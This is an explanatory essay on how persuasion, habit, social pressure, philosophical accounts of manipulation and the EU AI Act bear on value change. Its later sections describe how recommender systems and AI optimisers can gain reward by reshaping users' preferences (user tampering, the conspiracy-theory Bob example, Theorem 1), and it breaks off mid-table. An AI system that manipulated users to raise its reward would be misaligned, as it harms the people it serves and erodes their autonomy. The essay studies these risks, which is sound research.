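# How persuasion, platforms, propaganda and incentives change what people value, and what capable AI adds

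## What values are and how they change

A person's values are the things they care about for their own sake and use to judge many different choices. Examples include honesty, family, national independence and animal welfare. Value formation is how people acquire, revise or drop values. Most of it happens through ordinary life, including upbringing, work, friends, books, illness and having children. But some of the people and organisations that influence values want something in return. Governments want loyalty, advertisers want sales, social media companies earn money from the time people spend on their platforms, and AI companies train conversational systems partly on their users' approval. Philosophers call an influence manipulation when it works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgement, though they dispute the exact definition. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have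 measured many such influences, but nearly all of their measurements concern something narrower than a value.

### Why a person might stop eating meat

Suppose an office worker named Ana stops eating meat. Her colleagues can see the change, but it could have several quite different explanations.

She may have read that processed meat raises the risk of bowel cancer. That gives her a new belief about how things are, but her values may not have changed, since she already cared about her health and has only learned more about how to protect it. She may work in a new building whose canteen serves no meat and have stopped thinking about lunch, in which case she has a new habit. She may have made vegetarian friends and started to order what they order. Or she may have begun to care about what happens to the animals, which is a new value.

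An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as factory farming or a tax on beef. A preference ranks one option above another, such as lentils above lamb. Ana could acquire either in any version of the story, so neither reveals much about the cause. A better test is to ask what would bring her back to meat. If she stopped because of the cancer finding and it turned out to be wrong, she would probably order a sausage. If she stopped out of habit, a new canteen might undo it, and if her friends influenced her, a move to another city might undo that. If she stopped because she minds about the animals, she would still mind after any of these changes.

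Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, studied this last kind of change, which they call moralization. Something morally neutral gains moral significance, and a preference becomes a value. They argue that values last longer than preferences and are more central to a person's sense of self, and that parents pass them on more readily. Their clearest American example is smoking, which went from a personal taste to something close to a wrong as people came to believe that smoke harms bystanders. Something can also lose moral significance, as they think divorce did.

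A survey of 103 people who avoided meat compared 36 who had started for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had started for their health. The moral group rejected more kinds of animal food (23.8 against 19.9 on a scale from 9 to 27), found meat more disgusting, and had acquired more reasons for avoiding it, including some unrelated to morality or health. Contrary to prediction, the moral group liked the taste and smell of meat about as much as the health group did, so people's values can apparently change without their tastes changing. Because the study relied on a single questionnaire, it can't show which changes came first. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* reviews evidence that disgust may develop after people give meat up.

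Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, followed people through a university course or a short video course on how animals suffer for meat. The main predictors of who came to see meat as a moral issue were emotions, such as guilt or disgust, and "moral piggybacking". In moral piggybacking, a person connects meat with a principle they already hold, such as the belief that killing is wrong. If moralization usually works this way, many apparently new values are existing ones applied to something new.

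### Preferences that depend on surroundings

Economic models often take preferences as fixed and ask how well people satisfy them. Many preferences are endogenous, which means that institutions, advertising, habit and experience partly produce them. If Ana likes lentils because her canteen served them for a year, the canteen's manager can't simply point to her satisfaction as proof that the menu was right. (Adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what is out of reach, are a special case.)

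Preferences can also be constructed, meaning that a person works them out only when asked. People usually demand more money to part with an object than they would pay to get it. Query theory, proposed by the psychologist Eric Johnson and two colleagues, explains this gap by the order of people's thoughts. Sellers first ask themselves what is good about having the object, while buyers start with the drawbacks, and answering the first question makes it harder to think of answers to the second. When experimenters told sellers to begin with the drawbacks, the gap shrank or disappeared. Some survey answers probably change easily because the respondent had no settled view before being asked.

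### How researchers measure a change

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to a class on the ethics of eating meat or to one on charitable giving. Both groups read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charitable giving group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charitable giving group.

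Students change their lunches for many reasons, so the study includes a comparison group that goes through the same term. The best designs assign people to groups at random, so that only the treatment or chance can explain a difference between the groups.

However, people don't always take the treatment. The meat class included an optional video, which 33% of students reported watching and another 25% reported starting. Comparing watchers with everyone else would mislead, since students who choose to watch a film about factory farms may already be inclined to give up meat. An intention-to-treat estimate avoids this by comparing everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they took it. But including people who didn't take the treatment dilutes its measured effect. Suppose that offering a video lowers a group's meat purchases by 3 points on average, only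 half the group watches, and the offer does nothing to those who ignore it. The effect on the people whom the offer led to watch is then 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of answers in a group:

effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ SD

*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis by the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, pooled 41 randomised trials that tried to get people to eat less meat and found an effect of 0.07 standard deviations (SD). If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect that size moves the average person from the middle of the untreated group to about the 53rd percentile, a change too small to notice in everyday life. An effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. Adding 22 less rigorous studies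 raised the estimate to 0.2 SD, so looser methods seem to produce bigger effects. The 0.07 figure is itself rough. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two outside evaluators praised the paper's transparency but were critical overall and wanted a more systematic approach.

How long researchers track people can affect whether a change appears to last. Economics students who heard a lecture on meat, climate and health cut their meat purchases from about 58% to 54%. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes the effect as having largely faded by the end of the year. The lecture's designers later analyzed more than 100,000 meals over three years and found a drop of 5.6 points, with no sign of reversal. Most persuasion studies end far too early to detect either result.

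### Exposure, pairing, habit and company

Repetition can make people like something more. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment with invented political news, reports that reliable effects tend to appear after about ten presentations and that, for some kinds of material, the effect reverses after thirty or more. Food may need fewer presentations. In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, four servings were enough for children to come to like daikon, a radish they did not know, and to eat more of it. The control group, which got only small amounts, also came to like it more. The effect is not universal. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported on a team that looked for it with faces and did not find it.

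A second route is evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it repeatedly appears with something pleasant or unpleasant, as when advertisers show cars next to mountains. Across 214 studies, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (SD). The effect was larger when people noticed the pairing, which doesn't fit well with the popular idea that this kind of persuasion is hidden. Changing a view that people already hold seems harder. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) pooled 505 results from 23,845 people in studies that used pairing to try to change existing attitudes or behaviour, and found an effect of 0.21 SD. The effect was smaller when measured after a delay, and there were some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes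 and leave out failures. According to *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, it is still unclear how much of this happens outside laboratories.

Habit changes conduct first. A person repeats an action in the same setting until the setting prompts it with little thought. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of healthy habits such as flossing, stretching and eating fruit. In the two that reported median times, the medians were 59 and 66 days, but individuals took from 4 to 335 days, and in the study with the 59-day median only 23% of participants reached the threshold. Habit strength rose by 0.69 SD from before to after. This probably overstates the programmes' effect, because a before-and-after comparison also counts changes that would have happened anyway, and more than half of the studies had a high risk of bias. An earlier review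 of exercise programmes, which compared them with control groups, found 0.31 SD. A habit also need not change a person's values, and the Ana who eats in the meatless canteen may have no view about animals.

People also learn from those around them what to like and what to say. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* repeated the set-up with five actors and found that participants erred 33% of the time. When the researchers paid for correct answers, errors fell only to 25%. When the same method was used with political statements, participants went along with the group 38% of the time. Telling people from a distance what others do has a much weaker effect, at least for health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*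 pooled 89 studies and found a small benefit, which disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

### What a moved answer can mean

Someone who calls a short line long in front of five strangers very likely still believes it is short. Psychologists distinguish public compliance from private acceptance, and researchers using a survey can easily mistake compliance for acceptance. The problem is worse when participants can guess what the researchers hope to hear. In *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) ran three randomised trials of a 20-minute film. They designed the first to discourage polite answers, and asked people 12 days later what they had eaten. The film produced very large changes in what people intended to eat, but the researchers found no change in what they ate.

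Politeness to a researcher is a mild case of preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's 1987 term for stating in public, under social pressure, a preference that one does not hold in private. It goes further than keeping quiet, because the person expresses the approved view, often with supporting arguments. In Kuran's theory, people weigh the discomfort of lying against the damage honesty would do to their reputation, which shrinks as more people speak up. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. If ten people all privately oppose a policy and their thresholds run from zero to nine, the first speaks alone, the second follows, and eventually all ten oppose it openly. If the second person's threshold were two instead of one, only the first would speak and the policy would look popular, even though private opinion was the same. Kuran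 used this theory to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone.

Falsified preferences can become real over a generation or so. If parents hide their objections, their children grow up without hearing any, and may sincerely support what their parents only pretended to.

Researchers have some ways around the problem of respondents giving polite answers. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, without saying which. A random half get one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. Researchers can also use purchase records, and *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a trial of animal-advocacy pamphlets, used more than 200,000 of them. In their 2023 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that among students in a philosophy class, agreement that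 factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases. Meat's share held steady among students outside the class. Politeness is unlikely to explain the change in purchases, since few students would choose their lunch to please a lecturer.

Behaviour isn't a reliable measure of values either. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* found no detectable link between people's general moral concern for others and how often they ate chicken. Concern for animals in particular was only a slightly better predictor (a standardised coefficient of −0.07, where 0 means no relation). Questionnaires about values are also quite abstract. The best known come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into ten broad types, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Nezlek (2025), in *Rethinking vegetarianism*,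 used one of them in three samples from the United States and Poland and found that vegetarians rated benevolence as less important than meat-eaters did. In Schwartz's scheme benevolence mostly concerns the people close to oneself, so a new concern for animals could fail to show up in the results.

Good evidence that a value has changed would therefore have to combine several signs. The change should outlast the influence by months, and show up in private and when acting on it means giving something up. It should spread to choices that nobody mentioned, so if Ana now cares about animals, she should hesitate over a leather sofa. It should also persist if she learns that any one of the facts supporting it is false. None of the trials above checked for all of these signs. The meat classes come closest, and they establish a changed opinion on one issue and a modest change in lunches.

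### Optimising agents

An optimising agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses its actions by how much they improve some measured result. Examples include an advertiser who prints two versions of a poster and keeps the one that sells more, a campaign office that tests slogans on small audiences, and a learning algorithm that shows different posts to different users and adjusts to favour whatever gets clicks. An optimising agent need not understand what it is doing or have bad intentions, and the algorithm can affect people's values without having any concept of a value.

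The advertiser's test is designed much like the experiment on the philosophy students, except that it measures sales instead of opinions and receipts. But the advertiser acts on the result, repeats the test, and usually records nothing else about the people in it. Suppose one poster sells Ana lentils by telling her something true about her health, and another sells them by making her anxious about what her friends think of her. The sales figures don't show this difference, and the advertiser keeps the poster that sells more.

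## Manipulation told apart from persuasion and coercion

The poster that tells Ana something true about her health persuades her. The one that makes her anxious about her friends looks like manipulation, but philosophers disagree about why. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh. Coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, as when an employer threatens to sack anyone seen eating meat. Manipulation can't be everything in between, because many innocent kinds of influence involve neither argument nor threat. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview is trying to make an impression, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

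The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys attempts to define manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). He sorts most of them into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Writers about online platforms have also argued that manipulation is hidden influence, or that it is careless influence.

### Five influences on one person

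Suppose Ana gave up meat because she cares about animals, and two years later she is eating it again. Any of these might have contributed:

- Her father announces that he is going to make her feel guilty until she eats the Sunday roast, and then describes how hurt her grandmother will be.
- A leaflet from a producers' association lists the protein, iron and vitamins in ham. Every sentence is true, and the leaflet leaves out bowel cancer.
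- The ordering app at her canteen opens with the beef stew already selected. She can change it with one tap, but often doesn't.
- A butcher tells her that such a good cook deserves the best cut.
- Her social media feed fills up with barbecue videos. Nobody at the company chose them for her or wants to mislead her. The program that picks her posts selects whatever keeps her watching, and she watches these.

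### Getting around reason

Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what people do without any input from their deliberation. The standard example is subliminal advertising as most people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a cola. Noggle thinks popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well this works, though if it did work it would clearly be manipulation. But on this literal reading, almost nothing else would count as manipulation. Ana thinks about her grandmother, the leaflet and the butcher's compliment before she eats anything, so none of them bypasses her reason. Only the canteen app comes close, on days when she orders without looking.

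A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. It covers the father, the butcher, the app and the feed, but also wearing a suit to an interview, putting graphic pictures on cigarette packets and asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's place. It would also cover much ordinary moral change, since guilt and disgust can play a part in it, as Feinberg and colleagues found with attitudes to eating meat. The definition could be defended on the grounds that some emotions are reasonable responses to the facts, so appealing to them is a way of giving reasons. That defense requires a way to tell which emotional appeals are reasonable, which the definition was supposed to provide.

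The canteen app's preselected stew is a nudge, a small change in how someone presents a choice that steers people without removing any option. Defenders of nudges argue that some dish has to come first on the screen, so choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into other passengers, and who uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the push. By the same reasoning, the canteen manager still has to answer for choosing the stew.

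### Trickery and pressure

In trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these standards, and lying is the case where the faulty state is a belief. This explains why the leaflet is manipulative even though nothing in it is false, since it directs Ana's attention to vitamins and away from cancer. The butcher also manipulates her, provided he thinks her cooking is mediocre.

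It is harder to say whether her father manipulates her. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer because it applies the manipulator's own standards. On this account, if the father honestly believes Ana should feel terrible, he isn't manipulating her, because he is trying to give her the emotion he considers right. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which he manipulates her if the guilt is out of proportion, whatever he believes. The dispute is then about how guilty a granddaughter ought to feel. Neither version covers nagging, since a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may cause no false belief or misplaced emotion. Nor does either version cover the canteen app, since Ana believes nothing false about the stew.

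Pressure accounts start from cases like one described by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about consent in medicine. A patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor hasn't persuaded him, and hasn't coerced him either, since he could say no. Ana's father fits this pattern, but the leaflet and the feed don't, because neither makes it unpleasant to refuse. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept that it doesn't explain every case, and claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

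Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why people use one word for both. In 2025 Noggle proposed the Mistake Account, according to which trickery produces a mistaken state of mind and pressure produces a mistaken choice, because the person gives in against their own better judgement. This account fits Ana if she eats the roast while still thinking she shouldn't. But she may sensibly decide that one slice of lamb isn't worth a family row. Her father has then pressured her into eating it without her making any mistake.

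### Hidden influence and careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This clearly separates it from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also explains why online platforms worry people. Ana can't tell why a platform shows her the barbecue videos or how they are affecting her.

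The father's announcement is a counterexample to this account because he hides nothing. Defenders of the account can reply that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If Ana gives in, either she couldn't resist and her father coerced her, or she could have resisted and made her own decision for a poor reason. This reply is consistent, but it means that open guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are never manipulation.

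Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects instead that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert or lucky the target is. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, the salesman did not manipulate him, although he would have manipulated a less alert buyer by doing the same thing. Klenk adds that the account encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Counting attempts to hide an influence as manipulation would solve the salesman problem, but not the problem of Ana's father.

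Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. The test is whether whoever chose the method would still have chosen it if it revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this test to a meditation app's reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers want people to open the app more often and would send them even if they didn't show users why meditating is worthwhile. They aren't manipulative if the designers would drop them in that case.

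This description fits the advertiser who prints two posters and keeps whichever sells more well. It also fits the butcher, and probably the leaflet and the app. It fits guilt trips less clearly than Klenk suggests.

Klenk gives the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. He believes she ought to feel guilty about worrying them. If he mentions their fear because he thinks it is a reason for her to stay at home, he seems to be revealing a reason, though perhaps not a good one.

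The account also counts most selling as manipulation, along with much of what parents do with small children, because both are careless in this sense. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a morally neutral term, so whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, which gives up part of the clear distinction that the hidden-influence account drew between the two.

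| Account | Father's guilt trip | One-sided leaflet | Preselected stew | Flattering butcher | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses deliberation | No | No | When she doesn't look | No | Rarely |
| Trickery, by the influencer's own standards | Only if he thinks the guilt is undeserved | Yes, if its writers think the omission matters | No | Yes, if he is insincere | No |
| Pressure short of force | Yes | No | No | Slightly | No |
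| Hidden influence | No | If she couldn't easily spot the omission | If she couldn't easily notice it | Not if she sees through it | Yes, unless someone must intend to hide it |
| Careless influence | Depends on his motive | Probably | Probably | Yes | Depends on whose care counts |

Some philosophers conclude that manipulation cannot be defined. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects, and that cases can have more or fewer of them. This view fits the untidy evidence, but it gives little help to anyone deciding whether a borderline case should be illegal.

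### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The feed is a hard case for most of these accounts because nobody intends its effect on Ana. But even among people, manipulation may require less intention than it first appears. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone just by wanting them to do something and being reckless about how to get them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and she may be manipulating them without consciously meaning to. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans.

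The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers to whether algorithms manipulate people when they try out content and keep whatever raises engagement. One is that manipulation needs no state of mind, but then it is hard to explain why sunny weather doesn't manipulate Ana when it makes her want a barbecue. Another is that only beings with intentions can manipulate. On that view, an employee who picked barbecue videos to wear down Ana's resolve would be manipulating her, but a program that showed her the same videos in the same order would not. Some philosophers compromise by saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense.

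A more useful answer is to look at the designers, who chose the program's target and could have checked how the program was reaching it. If they took too little care to avoid manipulative methods, the program's influence is manipulative even though they never planned it. The feed differs from the weather because it has designers who could have acted differently. This approach works less well as systems become more autonomous and find methods that even careful designers would not have foreseen.

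In 2021, Klenk raised the possibility that machines can't avoid manipulating people, since most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons. This poorly describes today's conversational systems, which can set out the reasons on both sides of a question. But a system that can give good reasons may still choose its words for some other effect.

### Four axes for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't offer a single definition.

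A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. The feed has an incentive to give Ana a taste for barbecue videos if that makes it easier to keep her watching. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may have too little data or training to discover what increases its reward. A system without an incentive could also manipulate someone by accident, for example by behaving at random. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, and changing those incentives is one way to prevent it.

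They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind, and that designers remain responsible. One approach they discuss counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world. But researchers often can't read that model. Another approach is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. If barbecue videos stopped holding Ana's attention and the program switched to something that did, this would suggest it had been choosing the barbecue videos for their effect on her.

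Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it just by asking users, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and some will agree that it influenced them only because someone suggested it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This doesn't fit well with the definition of coercion they cite, limiting someone to a single acceptable choice. Ana knows what her father is doing and doesn't assent to it, but she can still refuse the roast and put up with an unpleasant afternoon.

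Harm is the most contested of the four. Manipulation can benefit people, as when a friend uses it to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner she has firmly decided to leave. By one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, so measuring harm requires a comparison. If we compare Ana with her earlier self, we blame the feed even for changes she would have gone through anyway. Comparing her with an Ana without the feed means deciding what she would have had instead, such as posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no social media. Even then, people will disagree about whether the difference is a harm. Carroll and colleagues conclude that precautions shouldn't wait for an agreed definition.

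### The European Union's legal test

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. An amending regulation published in July 2026 added two prohibitions to the same article of the Act, one on apps that create fake nude images and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

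The first condition in Article 5(1)(a) is that the technique be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission defines subliminal techniques, such as hiding images inside other images, as those that leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. This definition corresponds to covertness. Purposefully manipulative techniques are those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence or control someone's behaviour, which is closer to intent.

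The next clause requires "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the law without intending to distort behaviour, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the prohibition as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. This clause is in some tension with the word "purposefully" in the one before it, because a feed that nobody designed to deceive could meet the effect requirement without counting as using a prohibited technique.

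The distortion must also work by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. None of the four axes matches this requirement exactly, but it depends on the same kind of comparison as the harm axis. Finally, the Act requires that the practice cause significant harm or be "reasonably likely" to cause it, as the law firm Wiggin notes. Carroll and colleagues treat harm as only one possible part of a definition.

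Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The technique need not be hidden or deceptive, so open pressure of the kind Ana's father uses could fall under the provision if an AI system applied it to someone in one of these groups. The provision still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It does not cover ordinary weaknesses such as vanity, so it probably would not apply to an AI version of the butcher.

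Now suppose that two years of barbecue videos have left Ana caring less about animals. One of her values has changed, but both prohibitions concern behaviour. Under Article 5(1)(a), a lawyer would have to identify one decision, among several hundred lunches, that she would have made differently without the feed, and would also have to show significant harm. An explanatory passage in the Act says that harms can accumulate over time, so the slowness of the change isn't itself an obstacle. Ana, though, is healthy, enjoys her food and has no complaint. The animals are worse off, but the Act counts only harm to people.

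The test does not include incentives. Even if a company earns more as its users' values change, regulators cannot object under Article 5 unless they also show a prohibited practice and significant harm.

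## Why an optimising system may gain by changing its users

A social media company can earn more when its users change, even if nobody there plans to change them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A recommender is a program that chooses what to show people. If it chooses posts to get clicks, it can learn what people already like and show them more of it, or it can change people so that they become easier to please. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Russell's point is that a recommender predicts its users better if it makes them more predictable.

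Suppose Ana has mixed interests and clicks on one post in ten, while barbecue enthusiasts click on four barbecue videos in ten. If a few weeks of barbecue videos would turn Ana into an enthusiast, the feed could quadruple her clicks. It might lose some clicks during those weeks, because she isn't interested yet. A program that maximises only the chance of the next click would never show her videos she is less likely to click on, but one that maximises clicks over a year might.

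The argument relies on a chain of causes. Posts affect Ana's opinions and tastes, these affect what she clicks on later, and the company rewards the program for clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew this chain as a diagram and found no easy way to break it. Posts will always affect people, and people's interests will always affect their clicks. A program that ignored past clicks couldn't learn what anyone likes. Designers could instead score posts against a fixed model of Ana's interests, so that changing her would gain the program nothing. But if she then took up politics on her own, the feed would keep leaving out political news.

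They call the problem user tampering, and they distinguish a program that could learn to tamper from one that does. A program tampers if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make, with the same training, in a world where posts had no effect on people's interests. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers have mostly studied the problem with mathematical models and simulated users.

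### A model of people who change

Engineers often describe a recommender as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, which is a number scoring that step. The rule for calculating the reward stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, drop that assumption. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the rewards come from a person whose way of scoring things can change, and the system's actions can change it. The model has five parts:

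M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world. The state at step t is sₜ.
- Θ (theta) is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A single cognitive state, θ, covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take, such as showing a particular video. The action at step t is aₜ.
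- T gives the chances of what happens next. T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world moves to sₜ₊₁ and the person to θₜ₊₁, given where both are now and what the system does.
- R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that this version of the person gives to action aₜ when it takes the world from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards.

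The same action can now have several scores, depending on which version of the person is judging it. Someone has to decide which score counts, and recommenders already embody one answer. Many of them use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error to increase their total reward. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so the system adds up the scores of whoever the user happens to be at each step. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward:

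real-time reward = the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) from t = 0 to t = H − 1

A change in θ could be a new value, a new belief or a passing mood. The model doesn't distinguish between them, partly because existing methods for learning what people want can't either. Results about θ therefore apply to changes in values, but also to much shallower changes.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows. (The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix, where a mathematically identical example has a different story.)

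| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob hates the idea, so the first step of influence costs the system 100 points. From then on, the converted Bob is doing the scoring, and every further step earns 100. The totals are:

| Steps | Always show them | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
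| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob benefits the system from the third step onward. The system does not need a goal about conspiracy theories to do this, and it would steer Bob towards stamp collecting if the numbers were the same.

Philosophers and economists dispute whether the original Bob's scores and the converted Bob's scores can be compared on the same scale, so the converted Bob's happiness doesn't settle whether converting him was right. The original Bob also can't protect himself by giving influence a worse score. If he made the penalty large enough to outweigh all the later rewards, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

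Real-time reward can favour influencing a person even when every version of that person would prefer to be left alone. In another of the paper's examples, the original person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Because the changed person scores both options higher, over three steps a system gets 45 points by influencing the person twice and then stopping (0 + 20 + 25), but only 15 by leaving them alone throughout.

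Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, Theorem 1. It applies to a finite world without chance events, in which a person has two possible ways of scoring things and can't change back after switching. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

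This is because the system loses reward once, when it makes the change, and gains from it at every later step, so even a tiny gain eventually makes up for the loss. If the feed loses 50 clicks by changing Ana and then gets one extra click every ten days, it breaks even after 500 days. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be in practice, and it gives distant rewards the same weight as immediate ones. Designers often give later rewards less weight, and with a steep enough discount the extra clicks might never make up for the 50 lost.

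### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

One remedy is to let the system look only one step ahead. This works in Bob's case, because influencing him for one step scores −100 and doing nothing scores +10. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes many steps, because the system can't learn a plan longer than the period it is scored on.

A short planning horizon can itself cause harmful influence, as it does with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks at first than honest news does, but it leaves readers disillusioned with the site, and they click less afterwards. A system that plans one step ahead counts only the extra click, so it always chooses clickbait. A system with a longer horizon also counts the later loss of clicks, so it chooses the news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

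With a longer horizon, other kinds of influence may increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait when its designers extend its horizon, but then learns to get people addicted. There may be no horizon that prevents both problems. They also construct an artificial case in which influence is the best choice whenever the number of steps is odd, but not when it is even.

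### Eight answers to whose preferences count

If adjusting the horizon can't solve the problem, designers could change what the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores the outcome. They define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it makes the person develop differently than if the system had done nothing. This includes changes that are only side effects. Applying the definition, like measuring harm, requires deciding what the person would have had instead of the system.

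The paper also uses an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could push him into it, and he would then hate the life and wish he had never started.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Converts the original Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
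| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Yes, from three steps | No | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
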